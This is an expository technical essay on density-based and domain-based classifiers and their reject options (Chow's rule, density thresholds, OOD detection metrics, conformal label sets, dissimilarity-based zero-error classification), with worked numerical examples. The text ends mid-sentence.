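# Domain-based and density-based classifiers, and the rejection of unfamiliar inputs

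## What a classifier can do with an unfamiliar input

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Engineers usually fit the rule to labelled examples, and it must then handle any input it receives, including those that belong to none of the classes. Pattern recognition has two older methods for building such a rule. A density-based classifier estimates how often each class produces each kind of input, while a domain-based classifier estimates only the region in which a class's examples lie. Most neural systems instead reuse the scores or internal features of a network trained for ordinary classification.

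Tax (2001), in *One-class classification*, begins with the example of sorting apples from pears. People can do this by eye and can also pick out rotten pieces and dirt, but the second task is harder to automate. Tax plots each fruit as a point, with width on one axis and weight on the other, and draws a line between the apples and the pears. One odd apple lies in the lower right corner, far from the other fruit but on the pear side of the line, so the classifier labels it a pear. The classifier would also label a clod of earth an apple or a pear, because every point in the plane lies on one side or the other. Tax's remedy is a one-class classifier, a rule trained on examples of one class (here, all genuine fruit) that accepts or rejects each new input.

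### Densities and domains

The plane of widths and weights is a feature space. The d measurements of each object define a point x in a d-dimensional space. Tax assumes, as nearly everyone in the field does, that points close together represent similar objects.

The class-conditional density p(x|class) describes how probability spreads over the inputs from one class. The prior P(class) is the frequency of the class itself, for instance the share of apples in the heap. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of each class given the input:

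P(class|x) = p(x|class) P(class) / f(x)

Here f(x), the mixture density, is the sum of p(x|class) P(class) over all the known classes. It measures how often the known classes together produce inputs like x. A classifier that picks the class with the largest posterior makes the fewest errors possible, provided the densities and priors are right. Tax points out that nobody has the true densities and priors outside artificial examples.

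A class domain carries less information than a class density, because it doesn't record how often inputs occur. *Domain based classification* (Duin and Pekalska, 2016; written in 2005) defines a domain as a bounded set in feature space, meaning that the distances between its points are all below some finite number. (This sense of "domain" is unrelated to "domain adaptation", which means moving a model from one kind of data to another.) Each class i has an indicator function G_i(x), which equals 1 if the class accepts x as a member and 0 if it doesn't. Duplicates in the training set can be discarded, because a second copy of an apple adds nothing to the range of possible apples. Domains may overlap, and an input may fall inside several of them or none.

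A domain-based classifier does not have to reject any input. When an application requires a single answer, Duin and Pekalska measure the distance from the input to each domain's boundary. If no domain contains the input, they choose the class with the nearest boundary. If several domains contain it, they choose the class in which it lies deepest.

### An ambiguous input and a novel one

Suppose there are two equally common classes and one feature. The feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), in the first class and N(4,1) in the second. Three inputs illustrate how Bayes' rule chooses between the classes.

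| Input x | p(x\|first) | p(x\|second) | Mixture density f(x) | Posterior of second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.9997 |
| 20 | about 10^-87 | about 10^-56 | about 10^-56 | 1 − e^-72 |

The input 2 is ambiguous because both classes fit it equally well, but it is not unusual, since it lies only two standard deviations from either mean. The input 20 lies sixteen standard deviations from the nearer mean, so there is practically no chance that either class would produce anything like it. Yet the posterior probability of the second class is closer to 1 at 20 than at 4, the centre of that class.

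The division by f(x) causes this. The log odds in favour of the second class are 4x − 8, which is 0 at x = 2, 8 at x = 4 and 72 at x = 20. The odds depend on the densities only through their ratio, so multiplying both densities by a billionth leaves the posterior unchanged. At x = 20 both densities are extremely small, but the first is smaller by a factor of e^72, so normalisation gives the second class a posterior close to 1. Changing the priors doesn't fix this, because even if the second class made up only one input in a million, its posterior at x = 20 would still differ from 1 by less than 10^-24. At x = 2 the two densities are equal, so the posterior equals the prior. If the first class were nine times as common, its posterior there would be 0.9 and the ambiguity would largely disappear.

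The densities showed that 20 is strange, but applying Bayes' rule removed that information. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, conclude that scores which need not sum to one, such as functions of the distance to each class's centre, often make it easier to tell ambiguous inputs from novel ones. The same danger exists in classifiers that don't model densities explicitly, since neural networks can give confident outputs far from their training data.

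A normal density never reaches zero, so describing these classes by domains requires choosing a cutoff. With a cutoff of three standard deviations, the domains are the intervals from −3 to 3 and from 1 to 7. Both contain 2, and neither contains 20. Both also contain 1.2, where the posterior of the first class is 0.96. Either class could have produced 1.2, but the first would do so far more often, and only the densities capture that difference.

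### Two rules for declining to decide

Ambiguity rejection means declining to decide because two or more known classes fit the input about equally well. C. K. Chow gave the standard rule in 1957. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0, and a refusal some fixed amount c. Answering with the most probable class then has an expected cost of 1 minus its posterior, so refusing is the cheaper choice whenever that exceeds c:

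Reject x if the largest posterior is below 1 − c.

With M classes, the largest posterior is always at least 1/M, so the classifier rejects nothing when c is above 1 − 1/M. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow's later paper, analyzes how changing c trades errors against rejections. Chow's rule makes the fewest errors possible at any given rejection rate.

For two classes and c = 0.2, the rule rejects an input when the posterior of either class lies between 0.2 and 0.8. In the example above, these are the inputs between about 1.65 and 2.35. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need full posterior estimates. Posteriors of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a method can learn where the posterior crosses 0.8 without estimating its value elsewhere. This is a mild argument against modelling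 full densities if ambiguity is the only concern.

Chow's rule happily accepts 20. Novelty rejection, which declines because no known class fits the input, needs a separate test. Le Capitaine and Frélicot credit Dubuisson and Masson, in 1993, with first putting a threshold on the mixture density:

Reject x if f(x) is below a threshold t.

The older literature calls this rule distance rejection. With t = 0.001, it rejects every input below −3.25 or above 7.25. It does not reject the input 2, so a system that faces both problems needs both rules.

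In *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) applied both kinds of rejection to a car that must detect when its catalytic converter has aged past a legal emission limit. They had data from just two converters, a fresh one and one aged exactly to the limit, because ageing more of them on engine benches cost too much. They estimated the two densities from four features, set the cost of refusal at 0.3 and rejected as novel any reading with a mixture density below 0.02. A half-aged converter resembles neither reference, and they preferred to reject it rather than let Bayes' rule classify it as good.

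Then they found that the density threshold ignores direction. It marks both a half-aged converter (still legal) and a ruined one (far past the limit) as unfamiliar, without distinguishing between them. So they marked off two more regions by hand, "probably good" and "worse than bad", and gave each a uniform density, though they admitted that the uniform shape was wrong. Where they had no examples, they fell back on specifying where a class could lie. They had not measured false-alarm rates on other converters, so the paper shows how the rules work together but not how well.

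The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection by cause. Ambiguity comes from classes that overlap in the chosen features, or from a model too simple to follow the true boundary, and more data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty comes from broken sensors, gradual drift, inputs designed to deceive the classifier, or situations missing from the training set. The distinction affects the design, because a novelty test can run before the classifier as an independent filter and be added to any existing system, while an ambiguity test has to use the classifier's own output.

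It is possible to derive both rules from a single cost. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) charges c_in for refusing a familiar input, c_out for accepting an unfamiliar one, and 1 − c_in − c_out for a wrong label on a familiar input. Write m(x) for the largest posterior and q(x) for the density of unfamiliar inputs. The cheapest policy is then to reject x when

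(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m(x)) + c_out q(x)/f(x) > c_in.

If c_out is zero, the second term vanishes, leaving Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the first term vanishes, leaving a threshold on the ratio f(x)/q(x). The difficulty is specifying q(x), the density of unfamiliar inputs. Thresholding f(x) alone implicitly assumes that these inputs are spread evenly over the feature space. Tax makes that assumption explicitly, for want of a better one, and accepts that a different distribution would favour a different boundary.

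### Measuring the errors

A novelty test can make two kinds of error: false rejection, when it turns away an input that belongs to a known class, and false acceptance, when it lets in one that doesn't. Tax stresses how unequal the two are in practice. We can estimate the rate of false rejection from held-out examples of the known classes, but nothing in the training data lets us estimate the rate of false acceptance. A low rate of false rejection isn't enough to show that a test works, since a rule that accepts every input never makes a false rejection.

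Measuring the second error requires a source of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a third class, absent from training, follows N(7,1). With t = 0.001, the novelty rule wrongly rejects only about 0.06% of familiar inputs, but it accepts 60% of inputs from the third class. Raising t reduces the second error but increases the first. At a t of about 0.052, the rule rejects 5% of familiar inputs and accepts 9% of those from the third class.

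Researchers usually call inputs from a different distribution than the training data out-of-distribution (OOD), and familiar inputs in-distribution (ID). To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, they report the AUROC, the area under the curve that traces the trade-off between catching OOD inputs and wrongly rejecting ID ones. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random ID input, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The density score in the example reaches about 0.97.

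The other common figure, FPR@95, fixes one error and reports the other. Unfortunately papers disagree about which to fix:

- Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Their figure is a rate of false acceptance.
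- Gabetni and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*, set it so that the detector flags 95% of the shifted inputs, and report the share of familiar inputs that it also flags. Theirs is a rate of false rejection.

In the example, the same detector on the same inputs gets 9% under the first convention and 16% under the second. The second figure is worse because catching 95% of the unfamiliar inputs requires a threshold so high that the detector also rejects inputs in the sparse region between the two known classes.

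A detector can have a middling AUROC and still accept most unfamiliar inputs at its operating point. Karmacharya and colleagues tested their detector on an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On handwritten digits, the detector had an AUROC of 0.986 and accepted 3.5% of the images. On SSB-Hard, another test set of unfamiliar images, its AUROC was 0.726 and it accepted 83.8%.

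### Which changes should trigger rejection

A classifier should label some unfamiliar inputs and reject others, depending on why they are unfamiliar. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right label is still available, as when someone photographs the apples in poor light. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines this formally as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given the input stays the same. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model lacks, as when someone photographs a plum.

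*COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs, such as a badly lit photo of an apple, as in-distribution because a classifier ought to be able to label them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that most work on OOD detection likewise aims to detect semantic shift. They allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where designers may want a model to classify only inputs just like its training data. Gabetni and colleagues try to detect covariate shift itself, so they count flagging a covariate-shifted input as a success, while *COOkeD* counts it as an error.

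The two aims can also conflict within one model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested outlier exposure, a training method that pushes a network towards uncertain outputs on inputs unlike its training data. The trained network got better at detecting most of the new classes but worse at labelling familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A single strangeness score can't separate a new class from a familiar one that looks different, such as a plum from a badly lit apple, at any threshold.

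### Three positions

Defenders of densities hold that a good estimate of p(x|class) supplies both rejections at once, along with a probability for every answer, and that ignoring frequencies discards information. Duin and Pekalska reply that the frequencies in a training set are often an accident of how somebody collected it. Such a sample may still show how far a class extends, and they think the classifier should use only that. The third camp builds neither model. It takes a network that already classifies well and computes a novelty score from its outputs or internal features. This takes little extra work and can handle inputs as complicated as photographs, but critics object that the score measures something other than whether the input came from a different distribution. Much of the disagreement among the camps is about whether a training sample represents a distribution or only its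 extent. They also disagree about dimension, because a method that works well with one feature may fail with a thousand, and about what anyone can guarantee for inputs that nobody sampled. Even when a detector has good error rates, the system still has to handle the inputs it rejects, and it is safer only if the result is better than a wrong label.

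## The case for estimating class densities

If the densities and priors are right, the class with the largest posterior is the one most likely to be correct at every input, so no other rule can have a lower overall error rate. The error that remains, the Bayes error, comes from the overlap of the classes. In the earlier example, where two equally common classes follow N(0,1) and N(4,1), the best boundary is at 2 and the Bayes error is 2.3%, which is the lowest error rate possible for a classifier that uses only that feature.

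Working with densities also separates what each class looks like from how common it is. If the first class becomes nine times as common as the second, the boundary moves from 2 to about 2.55, and no new measurements are needed. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, gives the example of screening medical images for tumours. Tumours are rare, so developers can enlarge their share of the training set to include a good variety, then replace that share with the true frequency from medical statistics.

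This correction doesn't require densities. Bishop applies it to a network that estimates posteriors directly, by dividing each output by the class's share of the training set, multiplying by the new prior and normalising. But the division yields p(x|class)/f(x), not the density p(x|class), and the outputs don't determine f(x), which a novelty test needs. Densities therefore have the advantage of allowing both kinds of rejection.

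### From examples to a density

The simplest estimate is one normal (Gaussian) distribution per class. In d dimensions its density is

p(x|class) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−Δ²/2), with Δ² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The vector μ is the class mean. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. Δ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from the mean in units of the class's spread in that direction. Tax notes that the model is correct if every member of a class is a copy of one prototype, disturbed by many small independent influences. The model can't describe a class with two clusters or a curved shape.

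Two classic classifiers combine this model with Bayes' rule. *Linear and quadratic discriminant analysis*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains how they differ. Linear discriminant analysis gives all classes the same Σ. The terms quadratic in x then cancel when one density is divided by another, so the boundary is a straight line or flat plane. Quadratic discriminant analysis gives each class its own Σ, so the boundary can curve. If the second class in the example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the log odds in its favour would be 0.375x² + x − 2.69, which is positive when x is above 1.66 or below −4.33. An input of −10 would go to the second class, although it lies on the far side of the first, because the wider distribution has the heavier tail in both directions.

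With ten features, a single Gaussian has 10 means and 55 variances and covariances to estimate. When there are few examples relative to the number of features, the sample covariance matrix is a poor estimate. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the matrix with a simpler one that keeps the variances and sets the covariances to zero.

A Gaussian mixture relaxes the assumption of a single cluster by summing several weighted normal densities. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess and repeatedly computes the probability that each component produced each training example. After each round, it re-estimates every component's weight, mean and covariance, counting each example in proportion to those probabilities. The designer has to choose the number of components. Five components with unrestricted covariances in ten dimensions require about 330 parameters.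 Tax, who had only ten examples in ten dimensions in some experiments, allowed each component a single variance, which would cut the total to 60.

The Parzen estimate, also known as a kernel density estimate, goes further and puts a small normal density on every training example:

p(x|class) = (1/N) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, h²I)

Here the sum runs over the N training examples xᵢ, and I is the identity matrix. The only quantity to fit is the bandwidth h, the width of each bump, which strongly affects which inputs look unfamiliar. Suppose the training examples are 0, 1 and 2. With h = 0.5, the estimated density at 4 is about 1/3,800 of the density at 1, so 4 looks very unfamiliar. With h = 2, the ratio is about 2/5, and 4 looks ordinary. Tax chooses the h that makes the data most probable, scoring each example using only the bumps on the others. If each example's own bump were included, the best h would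 be zero, with an infinitely tall spike on every example.

Because the method assumes so little about the shape of the class, it depends entirely on how well the examples represent the class. It also uses the same h in every direction, so the answer changes if someone records weight in grams instead of kilograms. Training takes almost no computation, but the classifier must store every example and measure its distance to each new input.

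### Setting the threshold

A novelty test also needs a threshold. Tax fixes the acceptable rate of false rejection in advance and derives the threshold from the data. With 1,000 apples and a rate of 5%, the method computes the estimated density at each apple, sorts the values, and puts the threshold between the 50th and 51st lowest.

If the class is Gaussian, the squared distance Δ² follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, so the threshold can be calculated directly. A rule that accepts 95% of the class must accept every Δ² up to 3.84 in one dimension, 5.99 in two and 18.3 in ten. Real data are seldom Gaussian, so Tax relies on the sorted values instead.

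Using the same examples to fit the density and set the threshold slightly underestimates how often new inputs from the class will be rejected. The problem is worst with a Parzen estimate, because each training example has its own bump centred on it and so gets a higher density than an equally typical new input would. Setting the threshold on held-out examples fixes this but leaves fewer for the fit. Very small samples can't support a low rejection rate. With fewer than 20 examples, rejecting even one would exceed a 5% rate, so the lowest-density example alone determines the threshold.

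### Why low density should mean rejection

A low density shows that the known classes rarely produce an input. It doesn't follow that something else produced it, since rare members of a class exist too. Tax closes the gap with Bayes' rule. Let T be the target class, meaning everything familiar, and O the outliers:

P(T|x) = p(x|T) P(T) / [p(x|T) P(T) + p(x|O) P(O)]

Under Tax's assumption that outliers are spread evenly, p(x|O) is a constant u throughout the part of feature space under consideration. Dividing top and bottom by p(x|T) P(T) gives

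P(T|x) = 1 / (1 + u P(O) / [p(x|T) P(T)]).

The posterior now depends on the input only through p(x|T) and rises with it, so ranking inputs by density also ranks them by the probability that they are genuine. An input is more likely an outlier than not, and should be rejected, when p(x|T) is below u P(O)/P(T).

With several known classes, the mixture density f(x) replaces p(x|T). The threshold of 0.001 in the earlier example is right if outliers are spread evenly between −50 and 50, so that u = 0.01, and there is one outlier for every ten familiar inputs. If the outliers are spread only between −25 and 25, u doubles to 0.02 and the threshold should be 0.002.

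When outliers are uniformly distributed with density u, the probability of accepting one is u times the volume of the accepted region. For a given rate of false rejection, the best region is therefore the smallest one that holds the required share of the class. A level set, the region where the class density exceeds a threshold t, has this property.

To see why, we can compare a level set A, where the density is at least t, with any other region B that holds at least as much of the class. Outside the part they share, B must still hold at least as much probability as A. But the density there is at least t in A and below t in B, so B's volume can't be smaller than A's. For example, if a class follows N(0,1) and the false-rejection rate is 5%, the level set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. Cutting 4% from the left tail and 1% from the right instead leaves an interval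 of length 4.08.

All of this assumes that outliers are uniformly distributed. If they instead follow N(3,1), the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 accepts 15% of them. A rule that accepts everything below 1.645 also rejects 5% of the class but accepts only 9% of the outliers, even though the region it accepts has infinite volume. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, explain this with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that the best test thresholds the ratio of the outlier density to the familiar density. They warn that a density level set can perform arbitrarily badly if the novelties are far from uniform and overlap the familiar class. Their own method adds a batch of unlabelled inputs that contains some novelties, and trains a classifier to distinguish this batch from the familiar examples. This approximates the right ratio without assuming where novelties lie, but it requires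 collecting such a batch first.

### Density checks for neural networks

In the early 1990s several researchers proposed density estimates as a safeguard for neural networks. Industrial users hesitated to adopt networks because nobody could show that the outputs would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop (1994) addressed this concern in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Inputs that differ significantly from the training data are one important source of errors. Bishop examined how a network's reliability varies with the novelty of its input, and demonstrated a quantitative check on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines carrying a mixture of fluids. According to Tax, the check used a Parzen estimate. The network still classifies or predicts, while the density of the input indicates whether the training data give any grounds for trusting the result.

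The same year, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled normal medical signals with a Gaussian mixture that grew during training. They reused the threshold that controlled its growth as the boundary for novelty, so they had one fewer threshold to choose by hand. They applied the method to detecting epileptic seizures.

*Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* reports the most detailed of these early tests. Smyth, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, monitored the pointing system of a 34-metre spacecraft-tracking antenna. A neural network distinguished normal operation from three common faults, but thousands of rarer faults were possible. Smyth therefore added an "unknown" state with a flat density over a bounded range of feature values, much as in Tax's derivation, and modelled the density of familiar readings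 with a mixture of ten Gaussians. Bayes' rule then gave the probability of the unknown state, and the network divided the remaining probability among the four known states. A further model smoothed the estimates over time.

During a one-hour trial, the combined system assigned some readings between the eighth and tenth minutes to the unknown state. They looked like false alarms until an inspection of the sensor data revealed large disturbances of unknown origin. The network without the density model also detected an abnormality, but labelled it as one of the faults it had been trained on. In other tests, Smyth left known faults out of the network's training, and the system classified all of them as unknown.

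In the trial, a density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the combined system but was significantly worse at distinguishing the known ones. Smyth built the mixture on only two of the twelve features, partly because density estimates scale poorly with the number of inputs. Smyth also calls the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed", though setting a threshold directly is no easier to justify.

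### Answers with several labels or none

A single threshold on the mixture density has an awkward consequence for rare classes. If the second class in the running example made up one input in a thousand, f(x) at its very centre would be about 0.0005, and a threshold of 0.001 would reject its most typical members. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, avoid this by giving every class its own threshold and leaving the priors out. They estimate p(x|y) for each class y and choose a threshold t_y that a share 1 − α of the class's examples exceed. The classifier then outputs every label that passes:

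C(x) = {y : p(x|y) ≥ t_y}

A set with several labels suggests that the input is ambiguous, and an empty set suggests that it is novel. In the running example with α = 1%, the classifier accepts inputs from −2.58 to 2.58 for the first class and from 1.42 to 6.58 for the second, so the input 2 gets both labels and 20 gets none.

They contrast this with sets built by thresholding the posterior. A posterior threshold of 0.6 would give 20 the second label and give 2 no label, because neither class reaches 0.6 there. The empty set would then mark inputs that fit several classes equally well, when those inputs should get all of the matching labels. The density version can have the same problem. With α = 5%, the first interval ends at 1.96 and the second begins at 2.04, so 2 falls in the gap and also gets the empty set.

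Each class has its own density estimate, so an engineer can add or remove a class without retraining the rest. When the thresholds come from held-out examples, the procedure is a case of conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that this method turns an existing model into one that outputs sets of labels, which contain the right label at a chosen rate for inputs like the calibration data.

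Hechtlinger and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet. They removed the last layer of a trained network called Xception, which left 2,048 features per image, and fitted a separate kernel density estimate to each of the 1,000 classes. As a first check, they picked the class with the highest density for each image. This was correct for 72.1% of validation images, compared with 79% for Xception itself. Estimating each class separately therefore lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points, but the result still roughly matched that of the network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest.

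A cautious classifier often leaves out the right label. With α = 0.5, half the images got a set that included the right label, and the sets held 2.7 labels on average. A quarter of the images got no label, so the remaining quarter must have got only wrong ones. Raising α doesn't always remove the wrong labels first. For a picture of brain coral, the classifier gave both "brain coral" and "coral reef" at α = 0.8, only "coral reef" at 0.9, and nothing at 0.95.

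On images from outside the 1,000 classes, the classifier did what its designers intended:

- All 100 images of random noise got the empty set, even at α = 0.01, which makes acceptance easiest. This was an easy test, since an ordinary network, Inception-v4, gave its favourite label an average probability of just 8%, and a simple threshold on that score would have caught most of the noise as well.
- All 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock got the empty set at α = 0.5. Inception-v4 gave seven of them a label such as "spider web" or "poncho" with a probability above 0.5. This is better evidence, although at the same setting the method also turned away a quarter of genuine ImageNet images.
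- A photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston got the empty set once α reached 0.55. ImageNet has no boxing class, and Inception-v4 chose "volleyball" with a probability of 0.38.

They also altered 200 images to make a standard network misclassify them. When the images were changed as little as possible to produce any wrong answer, the set included the true label about half the time at α = 0.5, as it should, but it included the false label 38% of the time. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class changed the images more and mostly produced empty sets. The attacks targeted an ordinary classifier, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker also tried to keep the density high.

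The last experiment tested familiar classes whose images looked different from those used in training. A network trained to recognise gender in one collection of celebrity photographs was right 96.3% of the time on new images from that collection, but only 57.7% of the time on a second collection with less uniform poses. Density estimates on the network's features let the user trade one kind of failure for another by setting α. A low α kept the right label in most sets but often included both labels, while a high α reduced the number of false labels but produced many empty sets. Because this was covariate shift, these faces still had a correct label, so an empty set avoided a false label but also left out the right one.

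### How much data the case requires

Robert Duin argues elsewhere for class domains, but in a post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps he accepts the central claim for densities, that support vector machines, decision trees and neural networks can at most approach a classifier built on the right densities as the training set grows. On this view, these methods are popular because training sets are small. Duin argues that unless the number of examples per class is a multiple of the number of dimensions, the feature space is almost empty, and nobody can reliably estimate the density of training points around a new input.

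The ImageNet experiment falls short of that condition. It had about 1,200 images per class and 2,048 features, yet the density classifier still labelled 72.1% of images correctly. Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest that this is because a threshold only requires the estimate to rank inputs in roughly the right order. They call this ordering consistency, and it is a much weaker requirement than accurate densities. If the estimate were wrong by the same factor everywhere, even a factor of a million, it would still accept and reject the same inputs. This argument applies to accepting or rejecting inputs within one class, but not to posteriors, which compare densities across classes and go wrong if the errors differ from class to class. It also doesn't automatically apply to deep generative models, which are networks that estimate the density of whole images instead of features taken from a classifier.

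Duin's concession also applies only to errors on the known classes, and it depends on the assumption that the densities in the training set match those the classifier will be used on. More examples make a density estimate more precise, but if they all come from a single green grocer, the estimate describes only that grocer's fruit.

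## The case for estimating class domains

Learning theory usually assumes that the training examples are a random sample from the distribution that will later produce the inputs. In *The Science of Pattern Recognition. Achievements and Perspectives*, Duin and Pękalska base their case on domain sampling, which assumes only that the examples represent each class's domain. Every object that could turn up in practice must have a sufficiently similar object in the training set, no matter how often it turns up. For example, even one grocer's stock may show how small and how large an apple can be.

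### Samples with the wrong frequencies

Three applications motivate the weaker assumption. A face detector needs examples of images without faces, but their distribution depends on where people will use the detector, which its designer may not know. In machine diagnostics, engineers must cause some faults deliberately to get enough examples, so the mix of faults in the training set may not match the mix in service. In geological exploration for mining, one area may supply plenty of examples while another, where the distribution may be entirely different, is too expensive to sample.

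The induced faults are the best of these examples, since an engineer can take a machine from a slight fault to a severe one without knowing how often each degree occurs. The other two are less convincing. Images without faces include almost every possible image, so their extent is as hard to sample as their frequencies, and it makes more sense to describe only the faces. A new mining area may contain kinds of rock that the first one lacks, in which case a sample from the first area misrepresents the range of rocks as well as their frequencies. Duin and Pękalska claim in *Structural Inference of Sensor-Based Measurements* that class domains are usually stable when the context of an application changes, but they give no data on this.

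They also argue from how people learn. Someone studying the difference between Rembrandt and Velasquez gains nothing from a second copy of the same painting, and may learn most from paintings near the border between the two. In a post on 37 Steps, Duin makes the same point about teaching a child to tell goats from sheep. We show the child typical animals and perhaps a few borderline ones, not a random sample of the herd. Domain sampling lets an expert choose training examples this way. The same selection would harm a density-based classifier, because the extra borderline animals would raise the estimated density at the border.

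It is hard to check whether a sample covers a domain. Duin and Pekalska measure a test set's coverage by the largest distance from any possible object to its nearest test object, which should be small. But computing this distance exactly would require objects that nobody collected, and Duin and Pekalska later listed how to verify such samples as an open question.

### Classes that need not overlap

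A sample without meaningful frequencies can't provide posterior probabilities, so it can't show which class is more likely where two classes overlap. Duin and Pękalska therefore consider domain sampling appropriate only for classes that don't overlap. How much this restriction matters depends on why classes overlap.

Duin and Pekalska (2002), in *Possibilities of zero-error recognition by dissimilarity representations*, argue that most class overlap comes from describing objects by features. If an engineer records only shape and colour, an apple and a pear may end up at the same point, and error-free recognition is then impossible even with unlimited training data. Duin and Pekalska propose comparing whole objects instead, for instance two images pixel by pixel, with a dissimilarity d(x, y) that is zero only when x and y are identical. If identical objects always belong to the same class,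 d(x, y) is never zero for two objects from different classes, so the classes do not overlap.

Duin, Pękalska and colleagues, in *The dissimilarity representation, a basis for a domain-based pattern recognition?*, list what this requires:

- No physical object belongs to two classes.
- The raw measurements keep the classes apart. One check is whether people can still label the objects correctly from a screen.
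- Objects from different classes have a dissimilarity of at least δ, where δ is greater than zero.
- Small changes in lighting, rotation or the sensor cause only small changes in dissimilarity, and two measurements of one object differ by less than δ.
- The digital version of the measurements preserves the gap.

If a gap separates the classes, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example makes no errors once it has enough examples. The examples only have to be dense enough to show where the gap is, so we don't need to estimate a probability density.

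Duin and Pękalska (2016), in *Zero-error dissimilarity based classifiers*, turn this into a proof for two classes, A and B. Their rule amounts to choosing a radius smaller than δ and checking which class members lie within that radius of the input x. If there are only members of A, the label is A, and if there are only members of B, it is B. Without using any densities, the rule also rejects x as novel if there are no members of either class, and as ambiguous if there are members of both.

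The rule refers to all possible members of A and B, which no training set contains. They therefore add two conditions: a finite number of parameters generates every object, and each parameter has a limited range. A finite set of examples can then cover both classes, though "finite" may still mean a great many. With ten parameters and ten steps along each, it would take ten billion examples. They also give a formula for the finite case, which assigns an input y to A if

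Σ exp(−D(x, y)/s) over the examples x of A

is greater than the same sum over the examples of B, and to B otherwise. This looks like a comparison of two Parzen estimates, but s is so small that, for any member of either class, the nearest example outweighs all those of the other class together. The formula gives every input a label, so it has lost both rejections.

They wrote the paper in 2003 and couldn't get it published because, they report, it tried to prove "an obvious truth". The conclusion does follow easily from the conditions, so the argument is only as good as those conditions, and the same researchers supply several reasons to doubt them:

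- A handwritten 7 can be identical to a handwritten 1, as Duin and Pękalska concede in their paper on structural inference.
- In practice a classifier often describes each object by its dissimilarities to a fixed set of prototypes, which can bring the overlap back. If the only prototype is the number 5, then 3 and 7 get the same description, because both are 2 away from it.
- Some classes have no gap. A later post on 37 Steps names medical diagnosis from questionnaires and the detection of intruders in computer systems, where a minor change to an object can change its class.
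- Duin and colleagues report that an earlier experiment didn't reach zero test error even on what they had thought was a simple artificial example.

Even if all the conditions hold, the proof covers only members of A and B. An object from neither class still gets the label A if it lies close enough to A.

### Replacing averages with extremes

An average changes when some examples become more common, so a domain-based method can't use one. Duin and Pekalska replace averages with minima, maxima and centres, beginning with how to judge a classifier. The error rate is itself an average over the test set. In its place they use the worst test object:

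η(S|f) = min y(x) f(x), over all x in the test set S

Here y(x) is the true label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on the +1 side and negative on the other. The product is positive for a correct answer and negative for a mistake. A classifier that gets one object wrong by a distance of 2 therefore scores worse than one that gets a hundred objects wrong by 0.5 each. If distances in the feature space reflect real differences between objects, a large negative value means some object looks very much like a member of the wrong class. They accept that the score measures how serious the errors are and gives little information about how probable they are.

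Suppose a single feature takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 for five apples, and 8, 11 and 14 for three pears. The nearest mean classifier, a standard density-era method, assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. The means are 2 and 11, so the boundary is at 6.5, and the worst object is the apple at 6, with a score of 0.5. Duin and Pekalska replace the mean with the class centre, the point whose distance to the most remote member of the class is smallest:

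centre of class j = the point x* that minimises max ‖x − x*‖, over all examples x of class j

This is the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the class. In m dimensions, at most m + 1 examples determine it. The centres in the example are 3 and 11, which puts the boundary at 7 and doubles the worst score to 1. This classifier is optimal by the worst-case criterion when the two balls have the same radius, as they do here, so no other boundary has a higher worst score. Adding a hundred copies of the apple at 0 to the training set wouldn't move the centres, but it would lower the mean of the apples to about 0.1 and move the first boundary to 5.55, so the apple at 6 would count as a pear.

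They adapt other methods in the same way. Fisher's linear discriminant finds a direction where the class means are far apart relative to the variances, and the domain version replaces the means with centres and the variances with squared ranges. A neural network is usually trained by reducing its average squared error over the training set, while the domain version reduces the largest error. They see a severe drawback in using the largest error, because it is a distance in the network's output, which can differ greatly from the distance to the boundary in the input space unless the network is linear.

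The Parzen estimate also has a counterpart. Instead of adding up a bump on every example, the method takes the union of balls of radius h, one around each example. The radius is the largest distance from any example to its nearest neighbour:

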